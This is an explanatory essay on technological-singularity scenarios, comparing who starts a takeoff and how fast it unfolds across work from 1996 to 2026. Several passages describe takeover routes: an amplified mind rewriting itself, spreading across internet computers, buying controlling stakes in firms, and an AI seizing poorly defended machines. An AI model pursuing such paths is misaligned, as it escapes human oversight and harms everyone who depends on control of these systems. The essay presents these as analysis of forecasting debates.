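# Who starts a technological singularity and how fast it unfolds: initiator size and takeoff rate in scenarios from 1996 to 2026

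## What do the two axes measure, and where did they come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive technical change. If humans ever build something better at design than they are, it can build a better successor, which can do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". The word "singularity" is older. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how ever faster progress seemed to be heading for some essential singularity in human history.

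Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, faster progress would only produce more technology than people could properly absorb. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

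A superintelligence is an entity far more capable than the best humans at intellectual work. It may be a machine, or a person and a machine working as one. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The two axes measure two of the many things that people who expect a takeoff disagree about: how many people start it and how long it lasts. A singularity could begin with a lone programmer and unfold over a weekend, or it could involve the world's laboratories getting there together over ten years.

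### Vinge's routes and Vinge's rates

Vinge first sorted the possibilities by what becomes superhumanly intelligent. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could fairly call the users superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

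Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification (IA), which means increasing people's intellectual abilities by joining them to tools or computers. He already saw it at work in 1993, when he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He considered IA a much easier route than AI alone. It could also go unnoticed, because engineers who improve an interface or a network seldom think they are building a superhuman mind.

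Vinge's list of routes implies a number of people for each, though he didn't count them. An awake computer contains no people, an awake network includes everyone logged in, and an interface needs only one user. Ordering the routes by number of people gives most of an initiator axis.

The 1993 paper is imprecise about speed. Vinge expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered about the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He first treated a slow version separately in September 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to outgrow human limits through technology. Vinge then distinguished three possible futures: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. "Hard" and "soft" are now the common terms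 for very fast and slow takeoffs.

Vinge described mechanisms but gave no durations. He saw a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff with AI, while amplification might develop slowly and then turn explosive. The gentlest case was "Metaman", in which human society and its machines form one larger organism. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version had happened centuries ago.

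Hanson had wanted to pin down an argument for very rapid change, and was exasperated to conclude that Vinge's concept did not include speed. By "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow once superhumans existed. How fast they would follow was a separate opinion, which Vinge would not defend. Hanson's complaint was fair, and it also explains why rate makes a usable axis, since one can accept the event and leave its speed open. Even a single route can be abrupt or gradual. In his 2010 lecture notes, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge allowed that extreme amplification might happen abruptly, which he thought not especially safe, or gradually.

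### The spike and the swell

The explicit axes came out of an argument on the same list, four months before Vinge's three-way split. On 3 May 1998 Dan Clemmensen, who had written an essay on the subject two years earlier, restated his view in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* (Clemmensen, 1998). He expected a superintelligence to begin as one human working with one computer, needing only a mouse and monitor, and to arrive suddenly once somebody wrote the missing software. Another subscriber, Paul Hughes, asked whether only one intelligence would exist afterwards. Clemmensen thought so, but conceded that he had chosen one point in a wide range of possibilities. His reply of 6 May 1998 named three axes for that range: "initiator size", "rate" and "post-human population size".

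He had picked a single human on the first, "instantaneous" on the second and a single entity on the third. For initiator size, he also listed zero humans (an AI with no human component), a small group such as a workgroup at a lab, and, with a smiley, an internet mailing list. He gave the single human a large probability and the pure AI a near-zero one, because he thought a pure AI was harder to achieve than a collaboration.

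Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that people working with computers were the most likely path, but he did not believe in the lone inventor. Sandberg (1998) wrote on 8 May that no small group has the necessary breadth of knowledge, and that the work would take "a few years" and definitely more than a few thousand people. A day later, Clemmensen (1998) expressed the two positions as coordinates and called them the spike and the swell.

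| | Spike (Clemmensen) | Swell (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One human, or at most a few | A large part of the research community, perhaps all of society |
| How long the transition takes | Days or weeks | "Historically rapid", perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One, perhaps with humans inside it | Many |

Sandberg (1998) called this "a good summary" the same day, though he held open the possibility of "borganisms", collective minds made of many individuals, which would blur the bottom row. He had written "a few years" the day before, but he let "a decade" stand, which Clemmensen had followed with a question mark. The swell's duration is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three. That hardly matters when the swell is compared with a spike of weeks, but it matters a good deal for later scenarios whose durations fall in between.

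Clemmensen had borrowed the word "spike" from the title of a book by Damien Broderick. Broderick (1998) objected at once in *Spike or Swell* that he had meant it only as a catchy synonym for Vinge's singularity, a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate. He did not expect the rupture overnight, or even within a year. Sandberg (1998), replying to Broderick, thought the word worked well enough, because only speed and bootstrapping (each improvement helping to make the next) mattered in this discussion, and prediction horizons did not. The rate axis therefore measures speed rather than how opaque the future looks from here, and a swell could be as opaque as a spike.

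The bottom row of the table describes an outcome, unlike the other two. In Clemmensen's case the outcome follows from the rate, because a superintelligence that enlarges itself within weeks will have taken over before anybody can build a second. That leaves the other two rows as the axes, which describe a scenario's inputs. Both men traced their difference on these axes to a single issue, whether a first gain in amplified intelligence is enough to find the next one quickly.

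### Whose heads, and which clock

Clemmensen used initiator size to count two different things. When he wrote of "zero humans" on 6 May, he meant that the superintelligence has no human component, so he was counting the people who are part of the resulting mind. By 9 May the axis had become "transition initiation team size", which counts the people who do the work. If a thousand engineers build an AI that goes on to improve itself, the first count is zero and the second is a thousand.

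The initiator's size also depends on whether the owners of the hardware are counted. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), the essay that started this discussion, has the new mind spread across probably every computer on the internet. One person might write the last piece of software, but millions of other people own the machines it would run on. In 1998, Clemmensen compared the available computing power to a supercooled liquid and the unwritten software to a seed crystal that makes it freeze at once. He counted whoever supplies the crystal as the initiator. Sandberg used the example of a car, which no single human can build from scratch because it takes mining, metalworking, electronics, chemistry and other work. By that way of counting, nobody has ever started anything alone, and neither would the person who writes the last piece of software.

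The disagreement between spike and swell is therefore partly about definitions. But Sandberg also held that a whole community would have to keep working during the takeoff, testing different solutions in parallel, which is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

Initiator size can be measured by counting the humans in the person, group or system that does the work that sets off the runaway, leaving out those who supplied the computers or the earlier science. An AI that rewrites itself without help then has an initiator size of zero, however many people built it. Vinge used "initiators" much more broadly in 1993, when he wrote "We are the initiators". He meant humanity, which he thought still had some freedom to set the initial conditions.

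The rate axis needs a start and a finish, and the posts of May 1998 define neither. Clemmensen had come closer in 1996. He measures from the moment a technology-based entity "modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human" comes into existence, with intelligence defined as technical creativity. The entity first rewrites its software to make the best use of all the computers it can reach, which takes a few hours at most. Then it gains control of companies and orders new machine tools and more computers until it has enough machinery to operate without people. A planner of human intelligence would need a few days to three weeks for this second phase, and a more intelligent one might need only hours. He declined to predict what would happen after that. "Instantaneous" thus meant hours to weeks, not counting the years of software development beforehand.

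The same history looks slower if measured from an earlier starting point and faster if seen from a distance. Sandberg granted that his scenario, in which thousands of people work for years, might look from far enough away like a small fraction of humanity transcending almost immediately.

The measured length of a takeoff also depends on the choice of endpoint. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that merely runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, which is different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. A takeoff measured to the weak form may be much shorter than one measured to the strong form, which may never arrive.

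Recent authors define both the start and the end of a takeoff, but they do so differently. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a "discontinuous take-off" as one in which a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to let AI development run, describes a takeoff that begins with an "Automated Coder" and ends with AI that dominates the top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which research becomes 28 times as fast; a slower variant takes 36 months. These figures follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper presents them as an illustration, not as estimates.

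Forecasts of advanced AI can depend heavily on which milestone is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A casual reader might take these milestones for the same one, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Forecasts have moved much earlier since that survey.

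### From headcount to concentration

Eleven years after the exchange, Sandberg (2009) restated both axes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He found nine meanings of the term in use, including accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. He added that the event might also be local or global, and fast or slow. It is local if one entity or small group takes off, and global if the whole economy evolves. For speed he offered four timescales: computer, hardware development, human and historical. Clemmensen's spike looks odd on this list because in it new hardware is built in weeks. Sandberg had objected to this in 1998, citing the physical delays in building machines and the fact that people sleep a third of the time.

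Koichi Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, sorted by outcome instead. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, the English version of a paper from 2018, has four futures:

- In the singleton scenario one superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination.
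- In the multipolar scenario that outcome remains technically possible, but treaties, politics or the interplay of many agents prevent it.
- In the ecosystem scenario machine intelligence hits a limit before any agent can dominate, and many agents come to depend on one another and on human society, so that people can no more switch them off than they can the power grid.
- In the upper-bound scenario machines never reach human level.

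This scheme no longer includes the initiator. It sorts scenarios in large part by Clemmensen's third axis, the number of superintelligences afterwards. Rate is still among the six constraints that decide between the branches. To outgrow its present hardware, an agent has to test new physical ideas by experiment, and experiments can only go so fast.

Takahashi did fit Vinge's routes into his scenarios, and there the starting point still affects the outcome because of physical limits. Enhanced humans begin at human level and stay within the ecosystem scenario unless they find a way to renew their own physical parts. Signal delays over long distances slow a woken network's responses, and it ends in the ecosystem scenario or below it. Only the first route, the awakened computer, naturally raises the question of a singleton.

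Policy analysts Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) returned to two axes in *Advanced AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each, written for the Centre for Future Generations. In the Centre's web edition, *The future of AI*, the first axis is whether automated research drives rapid growth toward fully autonomous AI agents ("fast") or progress levels off into narrower systems ("gradual"). The second is whether advanced development sits with a single dominant actor ("centralised") or with several competitors ("decentralised"). Nine yes-or-no parameters underlie this scheme, giving 512 combinations before the team removed the implausible ones. "Automated AI R&D" is a yes when AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and "Clear front-runner" is a yes when one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest.

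The nine do not include a takeoff of under a month, which is the closest this scheme comes to the old spike. The team excluded it as an upstream factor that mostly raises the chance of misalignment, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. As a result, "fast" now means something slower than it used to. In the Centre's Take-off scenario, AI agents triple the pace of research during 2027, and a developer releases a suite of superintelligent agents around the start of 2029. That is much closer to Sandberg's few years than to Clemmensen's few weeks.

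The newest grid is in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which groups five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It separately scores how widely frontier development is spread, from a monopoly of a few companies and countries to open competition among many. The progress grouping mostly measures the level AI has reached by a given date rather than how fast it got there. In the group where progress has taken off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards, and the scoring would barely distinguish a leap made in one week from progress that had been accelerating since 2026.

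Both policy grids replace headcount with concentration, and the two are hard to convert into each other. Concentration measures how many organisations there are and how far apart they are. A national programme with ten thousand staff counts as one actor, though it belongs toward the swell on Clemmensen's axis. A lone programmer who finds the missing piece with a freely downloadable model would be the smallest possible human initiator, but in the most decentralised kind of world. The concentration axis also has no zero for an AI that starts the process by itself, so such an AI falls under whichever company runs it.

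The swap has a practical motive, because a government can track the number of large AI companies and the gaps between them far more easily than it can watch for a lone inventor. A few such companies already dominate frontier AI, as the Government Office for Science observes. The Centre for Future Generations included the front-runner parameter because a large lead would give the leading developer more time to work on alignment and make it easier for governments to intervene.

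Whether a lead is large, though, depends on the takeoff rate. If takeoff lasts three weeks, no competitor a year behind could catch up before it ends. In the 18-month takeoff in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the same competitor would begin its own takeoff six months before the leader finished.

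## Could one person with a computer start it?

Clemmensen argued for a lone initiator mostly in *Paths to the Singularity*, his April 1996 essay, which is only a few pages long. He thought he had lost it until Broderick, who had kept a copy, reposted it to another mailing list in January 2002.

Clemmensen first considered the technologies that others expected to cause a singularity. He thought an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, including more assemblers, might do it, mainly by producing enormous numbers of computers. He did not see how genetic engineering would produce smarter people quickly. Neural implants would help only if the brain had untapped potential and needed only a better connection to use it, which he considered unproven. He had little hope for AI by itself. The remaining option was a person and a computer working together, using equipment already on sale.

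### The scenario, step by step

The person in this partnership sets goals, recognises patterns and makes decisions. The computer stores and retrieves information, calculates, searches for correlations and presents the results. Clemmensen called this a practical division that needed no deep theory. He later added that the computer need not start at "human level" if a human provides the creative direction.

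Much of the essay is about the connection between the person and the computer. Clemmensen pointed to video games such as Doom, which already fed information to players as fast as they could take it in. New software would turn a problem with many variables into a moving three-dimensional scene, using colours, textures and familiar objects such as aeroplanes to represent the remaining variables. The person would respond with a joystick and a microphone, which he thought could carry decisions as fast as anyone can make them. He considered the display software the hard part. By 1998 he had replaced the joystick with a mouse.

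The scenario then has four stages. In the first, programmers improve existing software (operating systems, network programs, decision aids, programming tools) until a person using all of it together is modestly better at technical creativity than the best unaided human. Clemmensen named this combination the ">Web".

Over the next few hours, the >Web rewrites its own software and fills the internet's computers. It uses performance monitors, which show where a program spends its time, to decide which parts are worth speeding up.

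In the third stage, which lasts three weeks at most, the >Web acquires machinery. It searches public records for the companies with the best equipment and for those that need work badly enough to start on an order at once, then buys controlling stakes in them. It uses the first machine tools they deliver to build more. Clemmensen declined to predict the last stage, which might begin with assemblers.

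The first stage requires only a small advance on the best human, but the second requires an enormous one. Clemmensen wrote that the Web could discover, within an hour of coming into existence, whatever humanity could discover in the next five years. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so a pair that starts out slightly cleverer than one very clever person must almost at once make discoveries about 44,000 times as fast as all the world's researchers.

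More computers would speed up only the computer's share of the work. The person still sets the goals, spots the patterns and makes the decisions, and at one decision a second can make only 3,600 in an hour. Five years of the world's research surely involves more than that. For the timetable to work, the computer has to take over the person's share of the thinking very early, and a computer that can do that is the AI Clemmensen thought nobody could yet build. He seems to have seen the order of events this way too. In January 2002 he guessed that ordinary programmers would never create a general AI. They would write software that amplified people, and the amplified people would first enhance themselves and then program the AI. The lone human is therefore needed until the AI can be built, and may be dispensable after that.

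Even if one person starts Clemmensen's scenario, the third stage also depends on many other people until the new machines can replace the existing economy. Workers have to run the factories that fill the orders. Clemmensen worried that people who learned what was happening might decide work was pointless and stay home, while power stations and food deliveries still had to keep running for several weeks.

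### Why one person and not several?

Clemmensen's main reasons favour collaboration between people and computers over other routes, and only one of them bears on the number of people. Collaboration needed no conceptual breakthrough in cognitive science or neuroscience. Each tool along the way would also be useful immediately, so developers could improve the tools gradually and have customers at every step.

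That second advantage makes a lone initiator less likely. People buy useful tools, and buyers get the same boost as the inventor. If the tools improve gradually and reach everyone, many people should approach the threshold together. One person can get far ahead of the others only if the final improvement is large and kept private.

Clemmensen described the final improvement he had in mind on 7 July 1998, when a newcomer asked whether a superintelligence was supposed to emerge from the internet. He replied that the net would only be the raw material. A human programmer would create a "proto-SI", a first rough superintelligence, by joining a set of development tools into a chain, and would then direct its growth across the network. He thought it was reasonable to expect such a breakthrough because the productivity of software and hardware developers was horrible. In his view, the industry was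 still at an early stage, with a lot of room for someone to do much better.

Programming tools are a more plausible starting point than a joystick and a cockpit view of the data. They are themselves programs, so a programmer who works faster because of them can also improve them faster. One person might be enough, since a programmer can link existing tools without anyone's permission.

It doesn't explain why one person is more likely than five. The wording in the 1996 essay was "one or more humans", and the single human became the main version only in the posts of 1998. When Clemmensen set out his axes on 6 May that year, he recalled rejecting larger numbers because a joint mind of several people seemed harder to build than one with a single person. He conceded that this was "a weaker argument". The concession matters little if the alternative is five people in one room, because his dispute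 with Sandberg was over whether thousands were needed.

### The breadth of knowledge

Sandberg used the example of a car, which no single human can build from scratch, to show how many kinds of knowledge a superintelligence would need. He listed software engineering, interface design, hardware design, economics, the theory of complex systems, psychology, neuroscience and nanotechnology, and left the list open. He wanted a whole community at work because one expert in each field would not be enough.

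Sandberg also described how a small team would get stuck. If a person and a software-design system improve each other quickly, the limit eventually becomes how fast the person can take in what the screen shows. Further progress then depends on interface research, a different field with different experts. Once that is solved, the next limit may lie in a field even further from the team's own. He thought most technologies depend on others in this way to reach their full potential.

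Clemmensen replied on 9 May 1998 that the amplified mind would deal with these limits itself. The spike, Clemmensen wrote, assumes a first gain in intelligence that comes without solving the hard problems in all these fields. The improved mind then identifies and removes whatever is constraining it, solving some of the hard problems if necessary. In the swell, by contrast, each problem still takes a laboratory full of specialists. Interface researchers who find a better technique can't use it to make discoveries in computer networking, so they publish it, and the networking researchers apply it.

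Clemmensen had touched on the same difficulty two years earlier, when another subscriber, Eric Watt Forste, observed that the human species is a large store of computing power. Forste argued that a superintelligence would do better to consult human researchers than to ignore them, just as people look something up before trying to work it out. Clemmensen agreed that this would probably happen early on, but he expected the superintelligence would soon be able to work out an answer from first principles faster than it could get it from a person.

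This is reasonable for some kinds of knowledge. A fast enough reasoner could rederive a theorem sooner than a mathematician could type it out. But to find the yield strength of a new alloy, somebody has to make the alloy and pull on it. Sandberg's list contains both kinds of knowledge. Clemmensen's answer works for software engineering but works much less well for neuroscience or hardware.

Sandberg then asked whether the amplification would be general, and suspected that most techniques amplify particular skills. A person with an excellent programming aid who runs into a hardware problem would still have to learn nanotechnology, and it might be quicker to give the aid to a team of people who already know it. However, he noted that an interface might become so personal over the years that nobody else could use it without growing into it first. Sandberg mentioned this as a practical problem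 for the team, but it is also one of the better arguments for a lone initiator, because the owner couldn't easily pass the advantage on to others.

Both men agreed that historical precedent supported Sandberg. Clemmensen named movable type, the computer and the graphical interface as earlier inventions that amplified intelligence without causing a spike. He argued that a spike can only happen once, so the past cannot be a guide. That is true, but the same argument could defend any prediction of an unprecedented event, and it gives no reason to expect this one.

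### Engelbart's team

In November 2008 Robin Hanson raised a historical case much closer to the lone-initiator scenario than the printing press is. He was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist looking at the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions improving them repeatedly, selling little and keeping the best for itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. What would make this believable?

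He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to amplify human intellect, and he then led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Clemmensen would assemble his pair from more or less the same parts three decades later. Engelbart also understood better than almost anyone why such tools might improve one another.

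Engelbart's team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group dispersed. Hanson wrote that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". He doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. Useful tools take a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. The team illustrates Sandberg's objection, since it was a small group that had the key insights and still got nowhere near a takeoff.

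Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have succeeded but gave a different reason. He argued that most of the work of thinking happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe in themselves, and that a computer of that era could help only with the rest. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting is better than retyping, but it would not improve the part of the brain that comes up with good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%.

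A gain also has to produce further gains. Yudkowsky compared the mouse to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Such a compiler may become 50% faster when run on its own code, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding improvements. He used the letter k, borrowed from nuclear physics, for how much further improvement each improvement brings. If a first gain of size g leads to a second of size kg, a third of size k²g and so on, the gains add up to g/(1 − k) as long as k is below one. With k at 0.1, a first gain of 20% leads to a total of about 22%. The total grows without limit only if k reaches one. Yudkowsky wrote that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough", but that it might have been if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

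Being small lowers k further. Yudkowsky pointed out that a group that produces only 1% of the technical progress it uses can apply its private advantage only to that 1%. A 50% improvement in its own productivity therefore speeds up its overall progress by half a percent, so it might as well sell the tool. Engelbart's mouse eventually spread all over the world, but through other people's products and at the ordinary speed of economic growth.

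Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating tools, and asked whether he really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant, because only improvements that go into making better tools count. His was the stronger argument, and it also counts against Clemmensen's 1996 design. Clemmensen left goals, patterns and decisions to the person, so the computer would have improved everything except the thinking that Yudkowsky considered decisive.

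Engelbart's case is an imperfect test of whether one person could start a singularity. He never proposed to take over the world, he gave his ideas away, and his money ran out. Clemmensen could also have replied that in 1968 there was no internet full of computers for an improved mind to spread into. The case shows that good tools and a clear plan for improving them are not enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if spare computers were available.

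### The ten years to 2006

The spare computers were available in the decade after Clemmensen's essay. On 31 August 1996, he wrote that the quickest way to a superintelligence was to focus on software tools and the visual presentation of information, and that this would lead to the singularity within ten years.

The singularity had not happened by the end of August 2006, Clemmensen's deadline. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had remarked that he knew of no one else who predicted that year. Clemmensen replied on 25 January 2002 that the date was arbitrary and people should be careful with it, but that he still believed he was correct. As far as he knew, everyone else who had revised a forecast had moved it earlier, towards his. He argued that if progress was exponential, most people would not notice until the singularity was very close. Under his other model, a supercooled liquid that needs only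 a seed crystal, an individual or a small group could bring it about without warning. He concluded that 2006 was "a guess, but it is not completely ridiculous".

This is a weak defence. Other people's forecasts moved towards his, which showed that opinion had shifted, but opinion can shift for bad reasons. The rest of the defence is that an absence of signs is to be expected, but there would also be no signs if nothing was coming.

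One of Clemmensen's remarks makes the theory testable. He held that the breakthrough required gets smaller as more computing power becomes available. The chance that some programmer stumbles on it should then rise every year, and each uneventful year should count against the theory more heavily than the one before. In July 1998 he expected twenty more years of Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, to multiply computing capacity by about a million. That requires a doubling every year, which is faster than the law is usually stated. Even with a far smaller increase, a programmer in 2006 had much more computing power available on the network than one in 1996, and better tools to chain together.

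The missed date is weak evidence about whether one person could ever start a takeoff, since Clemmensen admitted that he had chosen it more or less arbitrarily. The failure is stronger evidence against his method. He thought that better programming tools and displays would be enough, with the human still providing the creative part. Developers kept improving both for decades without any programmer turning into a proto-SI. When people working with computers did begin to outdo the best experts at hard technical problems, they were using AI that could do creative work itself.

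### People paired with AI in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely one can predict the number of primes up to a given size. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Someone reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need about 520 days to read it. Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

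This is close to what Clemmensen had imagined, one person and a computer doing what no unaided expert had managed in more than a century and a half. But the work was divided differently. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account from the same month, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Junkai Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that finds one without random choices and in time proportional to the network's size. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal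 human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their statement in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

In Clemmensen's 1996 scenario, the human did the creative work and the computer handled the presentation. For the spanning tree, these roles were nearly reversed.

An earlier result from 2026 shows that the human may have to add very little. Anthropic staff had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved something new about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the humans did little more than tell it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". Anthropic reported that Claude then offered to write up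 the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and a third employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a version that a computer could verify.

These cases considerably weaken Sandberg's objection. He thought a small group would lack the necessary breadth of knowledge, and that only a community could test many solutions in parallel. A current model gives one person broad knowledge of every field on Sandberg's list, and 60 copies working through 650 failed ideas are a fair substitute for a group of specialists. But all three results were mathematical, and a computer can check a proof. None required anyone to make a chip or run an experiment, which is where Sandberg expected the physical delays and costly mistakes.

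If intelligence means technical creativity, then Alpöge and Claude together passed Clemmensen's threshold, at least in mathematics. In his scenario, the pair should then have rewritten its own software and spread through the internet within hours. Two weeks later, nothing of the kind had happened. Crossing the threshold in one field is evidently not enough to set off the later stages.

One reason is that neither November result improved the AI. Knowing how the primes are distributed does not make Claude better at finding proofs, and a faster way to connect a network does not make GPT-6.2 Astra better at inventing algorithms. In Yudkowsky's terms, these were large gains with a k of roughly zero. Nobody was trying to improve the AI, so the results don't show what a pair could do if it worked on the model itself.

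The other reason is that companies own the models. Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used Anthropic's model, and Khanna, Putterman and Song used OpenAI's. Clemmensen counted whoever supplied the missing software as the initiator. The software missing in 1996 was the AI, so by his rule the initiators here would be the large teams that built the two models. His lone programmer could take apart and rewrite every tool in the chain, but the user of a commercial model can only tell it what to work on, not change how it works. To do that, an outsider would need the model itself and enough computers to retrain it, and the companies keep both for the models used in these proofs.

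## Could a small laboratory group start it?

A laboratory that builds its own model can retrain it and keep the result private. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about whether a small project could get far enough ahead this way to start a takeoff alone.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an enormous impact, but disagreed about whether takeoff would be local, with one project outgrowing the rest of the world, or global, with everybody growing together. Hanson thought their biggest difference was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost no power to overwhelming power. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement".

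### Yudkowsky's case for a small project

Yudkowsky argued that the products of natural selection rarely improve natural selection itself. Cats and butterflies did not, and sexual reproduction is a rare exception. Similarly, people produced science and industry with brains that have the same parts as those of the first farmers. In both cases the designer stays much the same while its products accumulate. Yudkowsky called the unchanging part a protected level. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program down to the machine code would have no such level, so each improvement it made to itself could help it find the next.

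He also thought that small changes to the designer matter more than large amounts of knowledge. No training in good reasoning can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, whose advantage he attributed to "a few minor genetic quirks of brain design", and telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment doesn't help either. If the same holds for machines, a small team could find the right few changes and may gain more from them than from everything the rest of the world knows.

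Yudkowsky illustrated growth with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed v, the labourer covers a distance x = vt. If the speed instead rises in proportion to the distance already covered, so that dx/dt = cx, then x = x₀e^(ct) and the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to be flat below some threshold of ability and explosive above it.

Hanson replied that this was a theory of growth rates, and that Yudkowsky had not yet drawn any conclusion from it about inequality between projects. If two projects both double in ability every month and one starts two months earlier, the leader stays four times as capable as the follower. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't make a takeoff local. The leader must also grow faster than its rivals, either because it keeps its improvements to itself or because growth speeds up as ability rises.

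Yudkowsky thought both would happen. He focused mainly on cumulative advantage, where earlier wins help a competitor win again, and on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He also pointed out that many people can use the same good design at once, whereas an AI that seizes poorly defended computers on the internet can keep other AIs off them.

### What UberTool would need

Hanson challenged this view with UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools in private until it can enter most industries. He asked why people should believe a small team of AI minds could do this if nobody would believe such a business plan from a company.

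The plan depends on cycles in which tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Hanson accepted that such cycles contribute to economic growth and that a set of tools sometimes improves unusually fast. But these bursts normally run out. He counted at most three in human history that had permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool would therefore need an exceptionally productive cycle that no one else could use.

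Four days after introducing the company, Hanson listed what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor in a field and the next best. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy design", and when whoever takes a resource first can easily defend it. It is narrower when competitors can see and copy one another's work, share standards, or buy parts from one another, since a supplier profits from its customer's success.

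UberTool needs nearly all of these factors to favor it. Its tools must depend on a few insights that others won't find soon and that departing staff won't take with them. It must make most of what it uses, or its suppliers will take a share of the gains and sell the same parts to others. It must also pay its bills for years while selling almost nothing. Yudkowsky added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in the plan wouldn't act that way.

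There are historical precedents for both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Hanson conceded that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, which would be an extremely local takeoff. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, and he thought this was mainly because information had become much easier to copy. Yudkowsky considered the rise of life and of human brains better comparisons for AI than farming. But AI laboratories can learn from one another's research papers, which had no equivalent in genetic evolution. This favours Hanson's view, at least while people are still doing the research.

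Like UberTool, the large AI companies of 2026 put their best models to work internally before anyone else can use them. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text before later training teaches it to solve problems. A lower loss means better compression. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time, and 0.225 for a newer model that the company was using only internally.

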